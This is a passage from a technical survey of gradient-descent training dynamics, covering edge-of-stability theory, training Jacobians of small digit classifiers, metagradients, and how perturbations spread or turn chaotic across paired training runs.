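The central flow is accurate on many networks, but no one has proved that it must be. Proofs of convergence exist for narrower cases, and several use *bifurcation theory*, the study of how a system's long-run behaviour changes as a setting passes a critical value. In the double well, for instance, the minimum stops attracting runs when η passes 1, and a stable cycle of two points attracts them instead. On other losses, no stable cycle appears near the minimum, and the run moves far away from it.

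Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, gives a test that guarantees a stable cycle. Let l be a loss of one variable with a minimum where l″ is positive. If

3(l‴)² − l⁗l″

is positive at the minimum, then for step sizes slightly above 2/l″, runs that start nearby settle into a cycle of two points around it. The test favours losses whose curvature drops on both sides of the minimum, or differs strongly between the sides. For the double well, l″ = 2 and the third and fourth derivatives are both 6, so the expression equals 96. This agrees with the two-point cycle just above η = 1. Chen and Bruna had already used the same expression to prove that such cycles exist.

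A run that settles into a cycle doesn't diverge, but it doesn't reach the minimum either. Gan proves that the run does reach the minimum if we replace the variable with a product of two parameters, so that the loss is l(ab). The product ab then behaves as if it followed gradient descent on l with step size η(a² + b²). It first settles into the two-point cycle for that step size. The swings slowly reduce a² + b², which narrows the cycle until the effective step size drops just below the threshold and the run converges. The proof requires a small η, a start close to the curve of minimisers, and an initial sharpness slightly above 2/η.

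If the initial sharpness exceeds the threshold by a sufficient margin, the final sharpness is very nearly

2/η − 3(l″)⁴η / (3(l‴)² − l⁗l″).

For the double-well loss, the final sharpness is 2/η − η/2 for any starting point in the permitted region. On the curve of minimisers, the sharpness determines both parameters, apart from swapping them or changing both signs. Because of the instability, two runs that start close together with different values of a² + b² therefore end at almost the same point. Below the threshold, such a difference would lie along a flat direction and largely persist.

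Gan's condition holds for binary cross-entropy and for the squared error of a product of four numbers in two equal pairs, the case that Zhu and colleagues studied. For the squared error of a product of two numbers, the expression in the condition is exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. Liang and Montúfar's exact critical step size covers that case.

*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends the idea to losses that have any number of parameters and whose minimisers form a smooth surface. At each minimiser, the largest curvature must occur in only one direction, and the curvature must be positive in every direction that leaves the surface. The test generalises to the sign of the *first Lyapunov coefficient*, which is not a Lyapunov exponent. If the coefficient is positive, the swings across the surface settle into a two-step cycle.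 Meanwhile, the same third-derivative term as in self-stabilisation drives the run along the surface towards lower sharpness.

The theorem covers runs that start close enough to a minimiser whose sharpness is exactly 2/η. If the coefficient is positive there and the sharpness changes along the surface, gradient descent converges to some point on the surface. Gradient descent can therefore converge with a step size at the bound, which the descent lemma can't guarantee. But the result is local, so it doesn't explain how a run reaches that region. It also doesn't include progressive sharpening, because the gradient of the loss is zero on the surface. Some experiments suggest that the coefficient is positive in fully connected networks, but there is no theory of why it should be.

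### Why the curvature approaches 2/η at all

All these theories start near the threshold or assume that something pushes the sharpness towards it. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an argument that doesn't depend on where the run starts. Let d be the movement in one step and r a weighted average of the curvature along that movement. The step changes the loss by exactly

−½‖d‖²(2/η − r).

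The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Adding up all the steps gives

sum of ‖d‖²(2/η − r) = 2 × (first loss − last loss).

If the sum of ‖d‖² grows without limit while the loss stays bounded, dividing both sides by this sum makes the right side approach zero. The average of r, with longer steps counting for more, must then approach 2/η. This holds for every twice continuously differentiable loss, a condition that most ReLU networks don't meet. In Litman's experiments with a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average approached 2/η at four step sizes.

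Litman's identity puts the average of r near 2/η only if a run keeps taking large steps without much net change in the loss. On the loss 10x² with η = 0.05, a run that starts at x = 1 reaches the minimum in one step and stops. The average of r is then 20, the curvature of the loss, although 2/η is 40. The identity doesn't explain why a network's run keeps taking large steps without much net change in the loss, and for that we still need progressive sharpening and self-stabilisation. It also concerns the curvature along the step, though some point on each step has a sharpness at least as high as r.

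Litman also bounds how quickly two runs can separate. The paper mainly considers runs that start together and train on different datasets, but the part of the bound that limits the growth of an existing difference also applies to runs that start at different points and train on the same data. It uses the Hessian averaged along the line between the two runs, with its eigenvalues multiplied by η. Each step's excess is the largest distance by which any of these products falls outside the range from 0 to 2, or zero if none does. A difference can grow by a factor of at most e raised to the sum of the excesses.

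The bound is almost exact for two very close runs at the balance point of the basic model, where both the bound and the actual growth are about 1% per step. It is much too high when the sharpness alternates between 228 and 172. In that case the bound allows a small difference to grow by about 35% every two steps, while the difference actually shrinks by about 2%. This is because the bound includes the expansion at 228 but not the contraction at 172.

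## The training Jacobian of a small digit classifier

On a convex loss, plain gradient descent with a small enough step size produces a training Jacobian J with no singular value above 1. Belrose and Scherlis computed J for a complete training run of a small neural network and found about 500 singular values above 1, some by orders of magnitude. They attribute these to the non-convexity of the loss, but their run also did not meet at least one other condition for this bound.

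### The network and the calculation

The network sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The images come from the UCI digits dataset. The scikit-learn version has 1,797 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, according to the tutorial JAX AI Stack's *Part 1*. The network has 64 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs, which gives 4,160 parameters in the first layer and 650 in the second, or 4,810 in total. Belrose and Scherlis trained it by stochastic gradient descent with momentum for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), which brought the training loss close to zero.

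J has about 23 million entries. One way to estimate it is to nudge each initial parameter in turn and train again, but that takes 4,810 extra runs. Belrose and Scherlis instead used *forward-mode automatic differentiation*, which updates the derivatives alongside the parameters during a single run. Let P hold the derivatives of the current parameters with respect to the initial ones, and let V hold the derivatives of the velocity. At the start P is the identity matrix and V is zero. With heavy-ball momentum, each step then gives

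V → βV − ηHP, then P → P + V,

where H is the Hessian of the current batch's loss. After the last step, P is the training Jacobian. The memory this needs does not depend on the number of steps, but it grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Without momentum (β = 0), P is the product of the one-step matrices I − ηH. With momentum, J is not such a product, so the proof that bounds each factor doesn't apply.

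### Perturbations that grow, persist or shrink

Each singular value of J has an input direction and an output direction, and training turns a small perturbation along the first into a difference along the second. Belrose and Scherlis divide the singular values into three groups.

| Group | Number of singular values | Effect of training on a small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | About 500 | Grows, in some directions by orders of magnitude |
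| Bulk | About 3,000 | Stays almost exactly the same size |
| Stable | About 750 | Shrinks |

The groups have no sharp boundaries, and the rounded counts leave about 560 of the 4,810 values unassigned. "Chaotic" here means only that a perturbation is larger at the end of the run than at the start. It doesn't imply a positive Lyapunov exponent, which would require the growth to continue at a steady rate.

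In the bulk, the input and output directions are nearly identical, so training leaves a perturbation there almost unchanged. Even in the chaotic group, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is above 0.6, whereas it is typically about 0.014 for two random directions in a space this large.

Belrose and Scherlis also computed the singular values for LeNet-5, an image classifier with 61,706 parameters, which they trained for three epochs on the larger MNIST set of digits. Most of the values were again very close to 1. The matrix had 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days, so the pair did not compute the directions.

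### Why most perturbations persist

On a quadratic loss, a perturbation along a direction of zero curvature keeps its size, and Belrose and Scherlis explain the bulk this way. They suggest counting the directions that training affects by the rank of J − I, which on a quadratic equals the rank of the Hessian. Momentum doesn't change the size of a perturbation along a flat direction here, because the original and perturbed runs start with the same velocity and have the same gradient along it.

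Flat directions are easy to find in a digit classifier. If a pixel is blank in every training image, the network always multiplies the 64 weights attached to it by zero. These weights have zero gradient, so any change to their initial values lasts through training. The same is true of any combination of changes to pixel weights whose effects cancel out on every training image.

Another set of flat directions comes from the output layer. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the ten output scores, so adding the same amount to all ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can do this by adding a constant to all ten weights from any one of the 64 hidden units, or to all ten biases, which gives 65 flat directions. If the loss depends only on the probabilities, as cross-entropy does, J has a singular value of exactly 1 for each of them.

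A singular value can be close to 1 even if the curvature is not exactly zero. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.0001, plain gradient descent shrinks a perturbation by only 1% over 1,000 steps. The number of singular values close to 1 therefore depends partly on how long training lasts.

Several tests support this explanation. Belrose and Scherlis shifted the trained parameters by a distance of 1 along each singular direction and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. On test images, shifts along bulk directions had almost no effect, while shifts along chaotic and stable directions had a noticeable one. On images of random noise, all three groups had roughly equal effects. Bulk directions also mattered much more on test images with inverted colours, because pixels that were blank in training are bright in those images, so their weights affect the output.

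They then computed the derivatives of an untrained network's predictions with respect to its parameters. For the test images, about 600 singular values of this matrix of derivatives were extremely small, and the directions with the smallest values overlapped strongly with the bulk. For noise images, only 65 values were very small, exactly the number of flat directions from the output layer. So the directions that hardly affect predictions at the start are largely the ones along which perturbations persist through training.

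When Belrose and Scherlis trained the network on noise images, the bulk almost disappeared. Shuffling the labels of the real images changed the bulk little, because a flat direction depends mainly on the network's inputs. Runs from different random starts also had similar bulks. These overlapped far more than random subspaces do, although any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space must share at least 1,190 dimensions.

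### How far the linear prediction holds

Belrose and Scherlis tested how large a perturbation can be before J no longer predicts its effect. They moved the starting point along an input direction by distances from 0.001 to 1,000 and retrained each time. If training were linear, the final difference would equal the distance times the singular value and lie entirely along the output direction.

For a randomly chosen bulk direction, this prediction held almost perfectly up to a distance of 1,000. Along the direction with the largest singular value, it failed at a distance between 0.1 and 1. The difference also spread into other directions, and at distances above 1, more of it lay in those directions than in the predicted one. So the large singular values apply only to small changes in the starting point.

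### Training in a few directions

Belrose and Scherlis also trained the network while letting its parameters move only within a subspace. They used the k directions with the smallest singular values, the k with the largest, or the k with values closest to 1. Their text and a figure caption give different numbers for how many directions are enough.

| Directions allowed | Number needed, in the text | Number needed, in the caption |
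|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular values | About 300 | About 1,000 |
| Largest singular values | About 1,000 | About 750 |
| Values closest to 1 | About 4,000 | Not given |

The two versions differ even on whether training needs more directions when they come from the smallest or the largest singular values. The text gives the number needed for training to be "effective", while the caption gives the number needed for the restriction not to significantly harm the final test loss. A stricter standard could explain the higher number in the first row, but not the lower number in the second.

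In both versions, training needs far fewer than 4,810 directions, provided they aren't bulk directions. The bulk contains only about 3,000 directions, so the 4,000 with singular values closest to 1 must include about 1,000 from outside it. The directions with the 750 or 1,000 largest singular values include some whose values are not above 1, so these runs don't show that the network could learn using only directions that magnify perturbations.

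### What causes the growth?

Belrose and Scherlis argue that the singular values above 1 "are due to the nonconvexity of the objective", because gradient descent on a convex loss with a stable step size cannot produce them. A footnote defines a stable step size as one below 2/λ, where λ is the spectral norm of the Hessian, and cites Cohen and colleagues. The claim about convex losses is correct for plain gradient descent if the step size stays below this bound throughout the run. But a singular value above 1 means only that at least one of these conditions failed, and non-convexity is one of several possible causes.

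Momentum is another, since it can magnify perturbations on a convex loss. Suppose a quadratic has curvature exactly at the heavy-ball limit for β = 0.9. A perturbation of 1 becomes −2.8, then 4.42, and after t steps its size is

19 − 18 × 0.9ᵗ.

It therefore approaches 19 and stays there. Under plain gradient descent with the curvature at 2/η, it would stay at 1. Cohen and colleagues found that networks trained with momentum tend to settle around the heavy-ball limit, so such growth may occur in practice.

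The step size is harder to judge because Belrose and Scherlis do not report the learning rate, momentum coefficient, batch size or sharpness for the digit network. Their appendix gives settings only for LeNet-5, which they trained with the adaptive optimiser Adam at a base learning rate of 0.01. Adam's threshold depends on a rescaled Hessian, so 2/λ would not be the right test there either. A step could also exceed the threshold for a single minibatch, which can have much higher curvature than the full training set.

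The number of singular values above 1 is some evidence for non-convexity. On a quadratic, momentum leaves lasting growth only in directions whose curvature is close to the limit, and Cohen and colleagues saw only a handful of eigenvalues reach the threshold in their network. Negative curvature can act in many more directions at once. But the directions of high curvature may turn during training, so different steps could stretch different directions. If each step stretches six directions, a product of 84 steps can have as many as 504 singular values above 1. Non-convexity is probably a large part of the explanation, but the published measurements aren't enough to determine how large.

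### Runs that would separate the causes

The network is small enough that J can be recomputed under different conditions. The first three runs below use the full training set at every step, which removes the effect of minibatches.

| Run | Possible causes of singular values above 1 |
|---|---|
| No momentum, sharpness always below 2/η | Negative curvature |
| Momentum, with the same training time and low sharpness | Negative curvature or momentum |
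| No momentum, with a step size large enough for the sharpness to reach 2/η | Negative curvature or excess curvature |
| No hidden layer, but the original momentum, batches and step size | Momentum, minibatches or excess curvature |

If the first run still gave about 500 values above 1, non-convexity would be enough to explain them. For a fair comparison, the second run would need a smaller step size, about a tenth as large if β = 0.9. The last run has only 650 parameters, and its loss is convex if it uses cross-entropy. In that case, any value above 1 would have a cause other than non-convexity.

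Checking whether a growing difference changes sign at every step would also help, because under plain gradient descent this happens only if the curvature is above 2/η. Forward-mode differentiation already computes the difference after each step, so this check needs no extra runs.

Jiménez-González and colleagues have done part of this comparison. They trained a network with 64 hidden tanh units on MNIST, using the full training set and no momentum. Around each of 50 random starts, they made several copies with every parameter shifted by at most 10⁻⁸ and measured how quickly the copies separated. At a large step size of 10, the average Lyapunov exponent was about 0.68, so the distance roughly doubled at every step, which shows that rapid growth does not require momentum. In the example they plot, this growth lasted for about 30 steps before the distance levelled off.

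At small step sizes, no start led to exponential separation by their criterion. It appeared at step sizes between 1 and 10. Their measurements don't establish that excess curvature causes the growth, because negative curvature could also cause it. With a step size of 10, a curvature of 0.3 multiplies a difference by −2 and a curvature of −0.1 multiplies it by 2, so both double the distance.

The criterion also required an exponent above 0.05 per step. A curvature of −1 at a step size of 0.01 gives an exponent of only about 0.01, but over 1,000 steps this would magnify a difference about 21,000 times. The criterion could therefore have missed slow growth from negative curvature at small step sizes.

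### Derivatives through larger runs

For large networks J is too big to compute, but for many purposes we need only one number from the trained model, such as its loss on a test example. The derivative of that number with respect to a choice made before training is a *metagradient*. The choice might be the weight of a training example, the brightness of a pixel in a training image, or the learning rate at each step.

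Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, compute metagradients by working backwards through training. The row vector a holds the derivatives of the final number with respect to the parameters and any other optimiser state at some step. Going back one step multiplies a by the matrix of derivatives for that step, which is I − ηH for plain gradient descent. At the start of the run, a equals the final gradient times J. The calculation therefore uses the same product of matrices as the training Jacobian, but it carries one vector instead of millions or billions of columns.

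The backward pass needs the parameters from every step in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much memory. REPLAY, the algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training run. For a run of 10,000 steps split recursively into ten parts, it keeps on the order of 40 sets of parameters and does about five runs' worth of training steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the computation required as comparable to training, but Engstrom and colleagues call it "non-trivially more expensive" than training once.

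With standard training setups, the metagradients were often infinite and generally not useful. Engstrom and colleagues say this happens because the trained model changes abruptly as the training choices vary. They call a setup *metasmooth* if the derivative stays similar after a small change to those choices.

Measuring this takes three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small perturbation of the data, and one with twice that perturbation. The score measures whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the second run to the third as from the first to the second. It is an average over all parameters, with more weight on those that move further. It is 1 if every parameter keeps its direction and −1 if every parameter reverses.

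Engstrom and colleagues compared many ways of training a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 while perturbing the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard setups were not metasmooth. The metasmoothness score improved with wider networks, with batch normalisation before the activation function instead of after it, and with smaller final outputs. The smoothest setups were close to the best accuracy, and their metagradients were more useful for finding changes to the data that raised the validation loss.

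Metasmoothness depends on how steady the derivative is, while the spectral norm of J measures its size. In linear regression, for instance, the final parameters depend linearly on the target values. With a step size above the bound, a small change in one target can grow enormously, but doubling the change exactly doubles the effect, so the metasmoothness score is a perfect 1. A good score therefore doesn't show that perturbations stay small. Engstrom and colleagues leave the connection between metasmoothness and the edge of stability to future work.

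In smooth setups, the linear prediction can hold for sizeable changes to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (*MAGIC*, 2025) used metagradients to predict how a model's loss on test examples would change after removing a random 1% of its training data. They checked the predictions by retraining with the same starting point and data order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. But they also note that many standard training routines are not smooth, so these results describe setups suited to the method.

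### Slow growth over many steps

Longer runs can make metagradients unusable even if each step magnifies them only slightly. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As they worked backwards through the run, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over all 30,518 steps, this would multiply its size by 10⁵³ to 10⁶⁶.

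The largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A vector that starts with length 1 and grows by 0.5% per step passes that limit after about 17,800 steps, with 42% of the run left. In the experiment, 44.7% of the scores for blocks of training text were not finite numbers.

Lee and colleagues repeated the backward pass with a cap on the size of the metagradient, leaving the training run unchanged. All the scores were then finite, but they hardly predicted the effect of removing blocks of data and retraining. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 retraining runs per seed. Capping changes the derivative, so this experiment does not directly test the exact derivative. But an exact derivative of 10⁵³ would also be useless, except for changes far too small for a computer to represent.

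The predictions worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues tested four windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, and the median correlation was at least 0.86 in every window and at least 0.99 in three. In the smaller model, it fell to −0.08 when they extended a window to 400 steps. Growth of 0.5% per step magnifies a derivative only about sevenfold over 400 steps, so overflow can't be the reason. The derivative may have changed too quickly as the data changed, as in a setup that isn't metasmooth. Longer windows also used smaller batches in these tests, which may have contributed to the drop.

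The rankings of individual blocks also did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. In the digit network, by contrast, the directions that training leaves unchanged were similar across random starts.

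## Paired training runs of larger networks: how far a small perturbation spreads

For most networks, the training Jacobian is too large to compute. It takes less computation to train two copies of a network that differ slightly and measure how far apart they end up. Each pair of runs tests only one perturbation, but the method also works for perturbations that are too large for the Jacobian to describe.

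### Changing a single weight

Kwok and colleagues train a network up to a chosen step, copy it and perturb one copy. They then train both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order. Without a perturbation the two copies stay identical, so any difference at the end comes from the perturbation.

The main network is ResNet-20, an image classifier with roughly a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. The step size rose to 0.1 over the first 2% of training, a period called *warm-up*, and then fell steadily. At the start of training, changing a single weight by an amount well below the differences that computer hardware can introduce by itself was enough to send the two copies of the network to different solutions. Both copies still learned the task about equally well.

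To decide whether two solutions differ, Kwok and colleagues measure the *loss barrier* between them. For final parameters x and y, this is the largest value of

f(αx + (1 − α)y) − αf(x) − (1 − α)f(y)

as α goes from 0 to 1. It measures how far the loss on the straight line between the two networks rises above a steady change from one network's loss to the other's. On a convex loss it never rises above it, so a positive barrier proves that the loss isn't convex between the two runs. In the double well from the factorisation problem, the barrier between the minima at −1 and 1 is 1/4, the height of the crest.

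The barrier between two solutions can be positive even when a path of zero loss connects them. On the loss ½(uv − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) lie on the same curve of minimisers, along which the loss is zero. The straight line between them leaves this curve, and the barrier is 0.32.

Perturbations applied later in training had less effect. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

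A perturbation at the start goes through 125 more steps than one at step 125. For small perturbations, those steps must either magnify the difference or turn it towards directions that later steps magnify. The step size is still small during these steps. If the warm-up is linear, it is at most 0.025, so the threshold 2/η is at least 80. Kwok and colleagues don't report the sharpness, so the cause could be either curvature above this threshold or negative curvature.

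Two networks can also have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function, because swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Kwok and colleagues therefore looked for a reordering of one copy's units that would bring it closer to the other, but the reorderings they found didn't lower the barriers. Their search may have missed the best reordering, but reordering can't explain why the signals in the last layers of the two copies also differed more when the barrier was higher. Averaging the outputs of two ResNet copies gave better predictions when these signals differed more, as we would expect if the copies had learned partly different things.

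### Width, warm-up and pre-training

A wider network with fewer layers was less sensitive, as was ResNet-20 with a warm-up ten times longer. Combining the two changes lowered the barriers further but did not eliminate those caused by perturbations at the start of training. Switching to Adam made training more sensitive. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear, because the main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, while the appendix concludes the opposite.

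Networks that have already learned one task are usually less sensitive when they learn another. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and then continued training it on CIFAR-10, a stage called *fine-tuning*. Perturbations of up to 1% at the start of fine-tuning produced barriers of almost zero.

In language models, however, more pre-training sometimes led to higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from three points in its pre-training on several language tasks. On two of these tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They suggest that long pre-training may make a model fit the pre-training data too closely and leave it brittle, but they haven't tested this.

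### Distance without exponential growth

In the ResNet-20 experiments, neither the Euclidean distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training. Kwok and colleagues say this contradicts the linear approximation, but their formula gives only an upper limit on the distance, based on the largest expansion at any step, so slower growth is consistent with it.

The final distance was also almost the same for perturbations of very different sizes. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50, a perturbation of 0.001% at the start led to a distance of 39.4, and one of 1% led to 40.4. Training therefore magnified the smaller perturbation almost 1,000 times as much as the larger one. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases, so the loss showed no rise between the copies at that precision, even though they had moved far apart.

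This suggests that small perturbations grow quickly until they reach some typical size, after which their growth no longer depends on how they started. A curve covering all of training could easily hide the period of quick growth.

### Exponential growth with large steps

By contrast, the MNIST runs of Jiménez-González and colleagues separated exponentially for about 30 steps at a step size of 10. With their average exponent of 0.68, a perturbation grows about 12-million-fold in 24 steps. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) had earlier found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the step size, in a network with only 83 parameters (*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*).

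The network learned fastest at a step size of about 7.5, where it needed the fewest steps to classify 90% of test images correctly. Almost every starting point also began to show exponential separation at about this step size. Jiménez-González and colleagues argue that the instability helps the network search more widely. But larger steps also move the weights further, so the match doesn't show that the separation itself speeds up learning.

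*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, compressed each run into a single number per step. At a step size of 10, neighbouring runs settled down once the gap between them had stopped growing. The study also compared the end points of one run and 25 slightly perturbed copies at each step size. These stayed close together for step sizes up to about 7.5 and spread out widely above that.

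The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Kwok and colleagues | Jiménez-González and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | One hidden layer of 64 tanh units |
| Step size | Rises to 0.1, then falls | Constant, 10 |
| Threshold 2/η | 20 or more | 0.2 |
| Training data per step | Batches of 128 | The full training set |
| Perturbation | From one weight to all weights, at 0.01% of their initial size or more | Up to 10⁻⁸ in every parameter |
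| Distance | Square root of the sum of squares | Sum of absolute differences |
| Growth examined over | 25,000 steps | About 30 steps |

The choice of distance measure can't explain the disagreement. With 50,890 parameters, the sum of absolute differences is between 1 and 226 times the Euclidean distance. The initial noise was spread evenly over the parameters, so this ratio started near its maximum. Over 30 steps, the Euclidean exponent could therefore be up to about 0.18 higher than 0.68, but hardly any lower.

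The time window probably matters most. A perturbation of 0.01% can grow only about 10,000-fold before it is as large as the initial weights. With an exponent of 0.68, this takes 14 steps. Even with an exponent of 0.05, it takes 184 steps, less than 1% of the ResNet's training. A perturbation of 10⁻⁸ can grow exponentially for much longer.

The step sizes are hard to compare because growth depends on the step size multiplied by the curvature. In the MNIST network, the sharpness eventually settled close to 2/η at step sizes of 7.5 and 10. We don't know whether the ResNet was near its own threshold. Its schedule would also have slowed any growth, because small steps at the start limit the growth from negative curvature and shrinking steps later raise the threshold.

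Batch noise is unlikely to explain the slower growth, because both copies of the ResNet received the same batches and high curvature in single batches would tend to make perturbations grow faster. A more direct comparison would perturb the ResNet by 10⁻⁸, in high enough precision, and record the distance between the two copies at every step for the first few hundred steps.

### Attempts to name the cause

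In *A Chaos Theory Approach to Understand Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Sasdelli, Ajanthan and colleagues linked the growth of perturbations to negative curvature. They treat training as a continuous flow and assume that the Hessian changes slowly. A perturbation along an eigenvector with curvature λ then grows like e^(−ηλt) after t steps, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is η times the size of the most negative curvature.

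The continuous approximation works well for small steps but misses the growth caused by excess positive curvature. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of −5, it gives an exponent of 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.41. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the perturbation by −1.5, so the exact exponent is again 0.41, but the approximation gives −2.5, which would mean the perturbation shrinks quickly.

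In their experiments on CIFAR-10, however, the largest curvature was usually close to 1/η, half the threshold. At that curvature, a step almost removes a perturbation along the sharpest direction, so negative curvature was the more likely source of growth. They found several unstable directions throughout training, and a small difference grew by a factor of e within tens of steps. At a factor of e every 30 steps, a difference would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³ in 3,000 steps. The difference between real runs can't grow this fast for long, so either the unstable directions keep changing or the difference soon becomes too large for the linear approximation.

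In *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (2022), Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf kept the steps discrete, which gave them both conditions for a perturbation to grow in a single step: curvature below 0 or above 2/η. They calculated the full Hessian at every step for small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. For most of training, almost no eigenvalues exceeded 2/η, so nearly all the expanding directions had negative curvature.

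They then removed the part of each update along the negative-curvature directions, and the networks learned much less well. Removing the part along positive-curvature directions did little harm. They conclude that training with stochastic gradient descent cannot avoid locally chaotic behaviour without worse performance.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because removing these updates stops the network from moving along directions it may need to move along for other reasons. In the double well, a run that starts at 0.01 has negative curvature in its only direction, so without that part of the update it never leaves the crest. Fixed-length steps would take it down the slope without magnifying differences between runs, because two runs on the same side would move equally far. The guarantee that the modified method prevents exponential separation also has a gap. The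 formula for how perturbations evolve treats the removed directions as fixed, but they depend on the current parameters, so neighbouring runs remove slightly different parts of their updates.

Herrmann and colleagues also measured growth over whole runs. The largest Lyapunov exponent, computed up to each step, began above zero and fell towards it, as we would expect from a short burst of growth. If a perturbation grows 1,000-fold in the first 100 steps and then stays the same size, its average exponent is 0.07 at step 100 and 0.0007 at step 10,000.

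The distance between paired runs kept increasing slowly after the networks had reached their best accuracy. It fitted the formula √(at² + bt), where t is the number of steps and a and b are constants. The first term describes a steady drift and the second a random walk. For perturbations with an initial length of 0.1, the distance reached about 1 in the plotted example and had not levelled off. This growth is slower than exponential, as in the ResNet results, but the networks remained sensitive to how they started.

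### Is the edge of stability chaotic?

Chaos usually means that runs stay in a bounded region while nearby runs separate exponentially, with a positive exponent in the long run. By this definition, a run that settles at a stable minimum isn't chaotic, however much it magnified perturbations before settling. The exponential growth in the MNIST experiments is therefore transient chaos, which ends when the runs settle.

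Damian and colleagues call training at the edge of stability "far from being chaotic", based on how closely their simple model predicts the loss and sharpness. Gan's proof that runs converge near some minimisers also supports the view that training is regular.

In *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, Ly and Gong (2025) model the loss as a landscape with structure at many scales and connect the edge of stability with an "extended edge of chaos". In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) credit Ly and Gong with showing that sharpness above 2/η is enough to cause chaos.

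Tuci and colleagues also argue that if a perturbation lies along an eigenvector whose curvature exceeds 2/η, the next step magnifies it, and that if this holds on average along the run, the Lyapunov exponent is positive. The condition is much harder to meet on average than at a single step. In the earlier example where the sharpness alternates around the threshold, it holds at every second step but fails on average.

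The perturbation must also stay in directions that expand. In a small transformer described in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, several Hessian eigenvalues were 5% to 14% above 2/η, so a single step multiplies a perturbation along one of the corresponding eigenvectors by a factor between −1.10 and −1.28. But the top eigenvalues changed order at every step, so the direction that expands most at one step may expand less at the next. As the step size increased, training went from a regular two-step cycle to irregular oscillation, so both sides of the dispute could be right about different step sizes.

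The paired runs don't establish whether training is chaotic at the edge of stability. In the MNIST network, the runs separated exponentially in the first few dozen steps, and Jiménez-González and colleagues describe this as a forerunner of the edge of stability, which the network reaches later. A direct test would involve perturbing the run after the sharpness has settled at 2/η and measuring the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed runs at each step. It would also need to separate swings along the top eigenvectors from movement along the valley, since the swings could be chaotic while the average path is not.

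### Unpredictable destinations

Runs can also be sensitive in where they end, not only in how quickly they separate from their neighbours. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) studies a network with two tanh hidden units and four weights, trained on eight data points. If the two units start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. At a step size of 2.7, these runs never settle at a point. Their two Lyapunov exponents are 0.1192 and −0.1039, and the positive one means that the runs are chaotic even in the long run.

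If the units differ slightly, the difference shrinks on average, with a largest exponent of −0.0190, but it can grow temporarily. The exponent was positive over 28.9% of 32-step stretches and 0.7% of 512-step stretches. Some starting points close to the set of identical units therefore end up somewhere else. These points are so thoroughly mixed with the others that every neighbourhood contains some of them. This is called a *riddled basin*.

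Ly and Gong measure the fraction of pairs of starting points, at most ε apart, that lead to different destinations. In the small network, this fraction is proportional to ε^0.08. Specifying the starting point ten times more precisely therefore reduces wrong predictions of the destination by only 17%, and halving them requires nearly 6,000 times more precision. For the fractal boundary in the factorisation problem, a tenfold improvement in precision cuts wrong predictions to about a sixth.

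Ly and Gong repeated the test on deep networks, training about 500,000 in all. In their main example, an image classifier trained on digits with half the labels randomised, the exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, so more precise starting points made no measurable difference. The result was the same on ordinary processors with fully repeatable arithmetic, which rules out accumulated random errors as the cause. They report similar behaviour without the random labels, and when comparing what the networks compute instead of their final parameters.

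These results are consistent with riddled basins but don't prove that deep networks have them, because a burst of exponential growth could produce the same pattern. If early training magnifies every difference by more than 10¹⁰ and the run then settles at one of many solutions, the fraction of mismatches will be constant across the tested range. It would fall only for smaller perturbations, which ordinary computer arithmetic might not represent. In either case, the result of training can be unpredictable in practice even though each run eventually settles down.

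### The sharpness dimension

Tuci and colleagues use expansion and contraction to predict how well a network will generalise to new data. If training with a constant step size continued forever, runs might keep moving within a bounded set, the *attractor*, instead of converging to a point. They propose that generalisation depends on the dimension of this set, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters.

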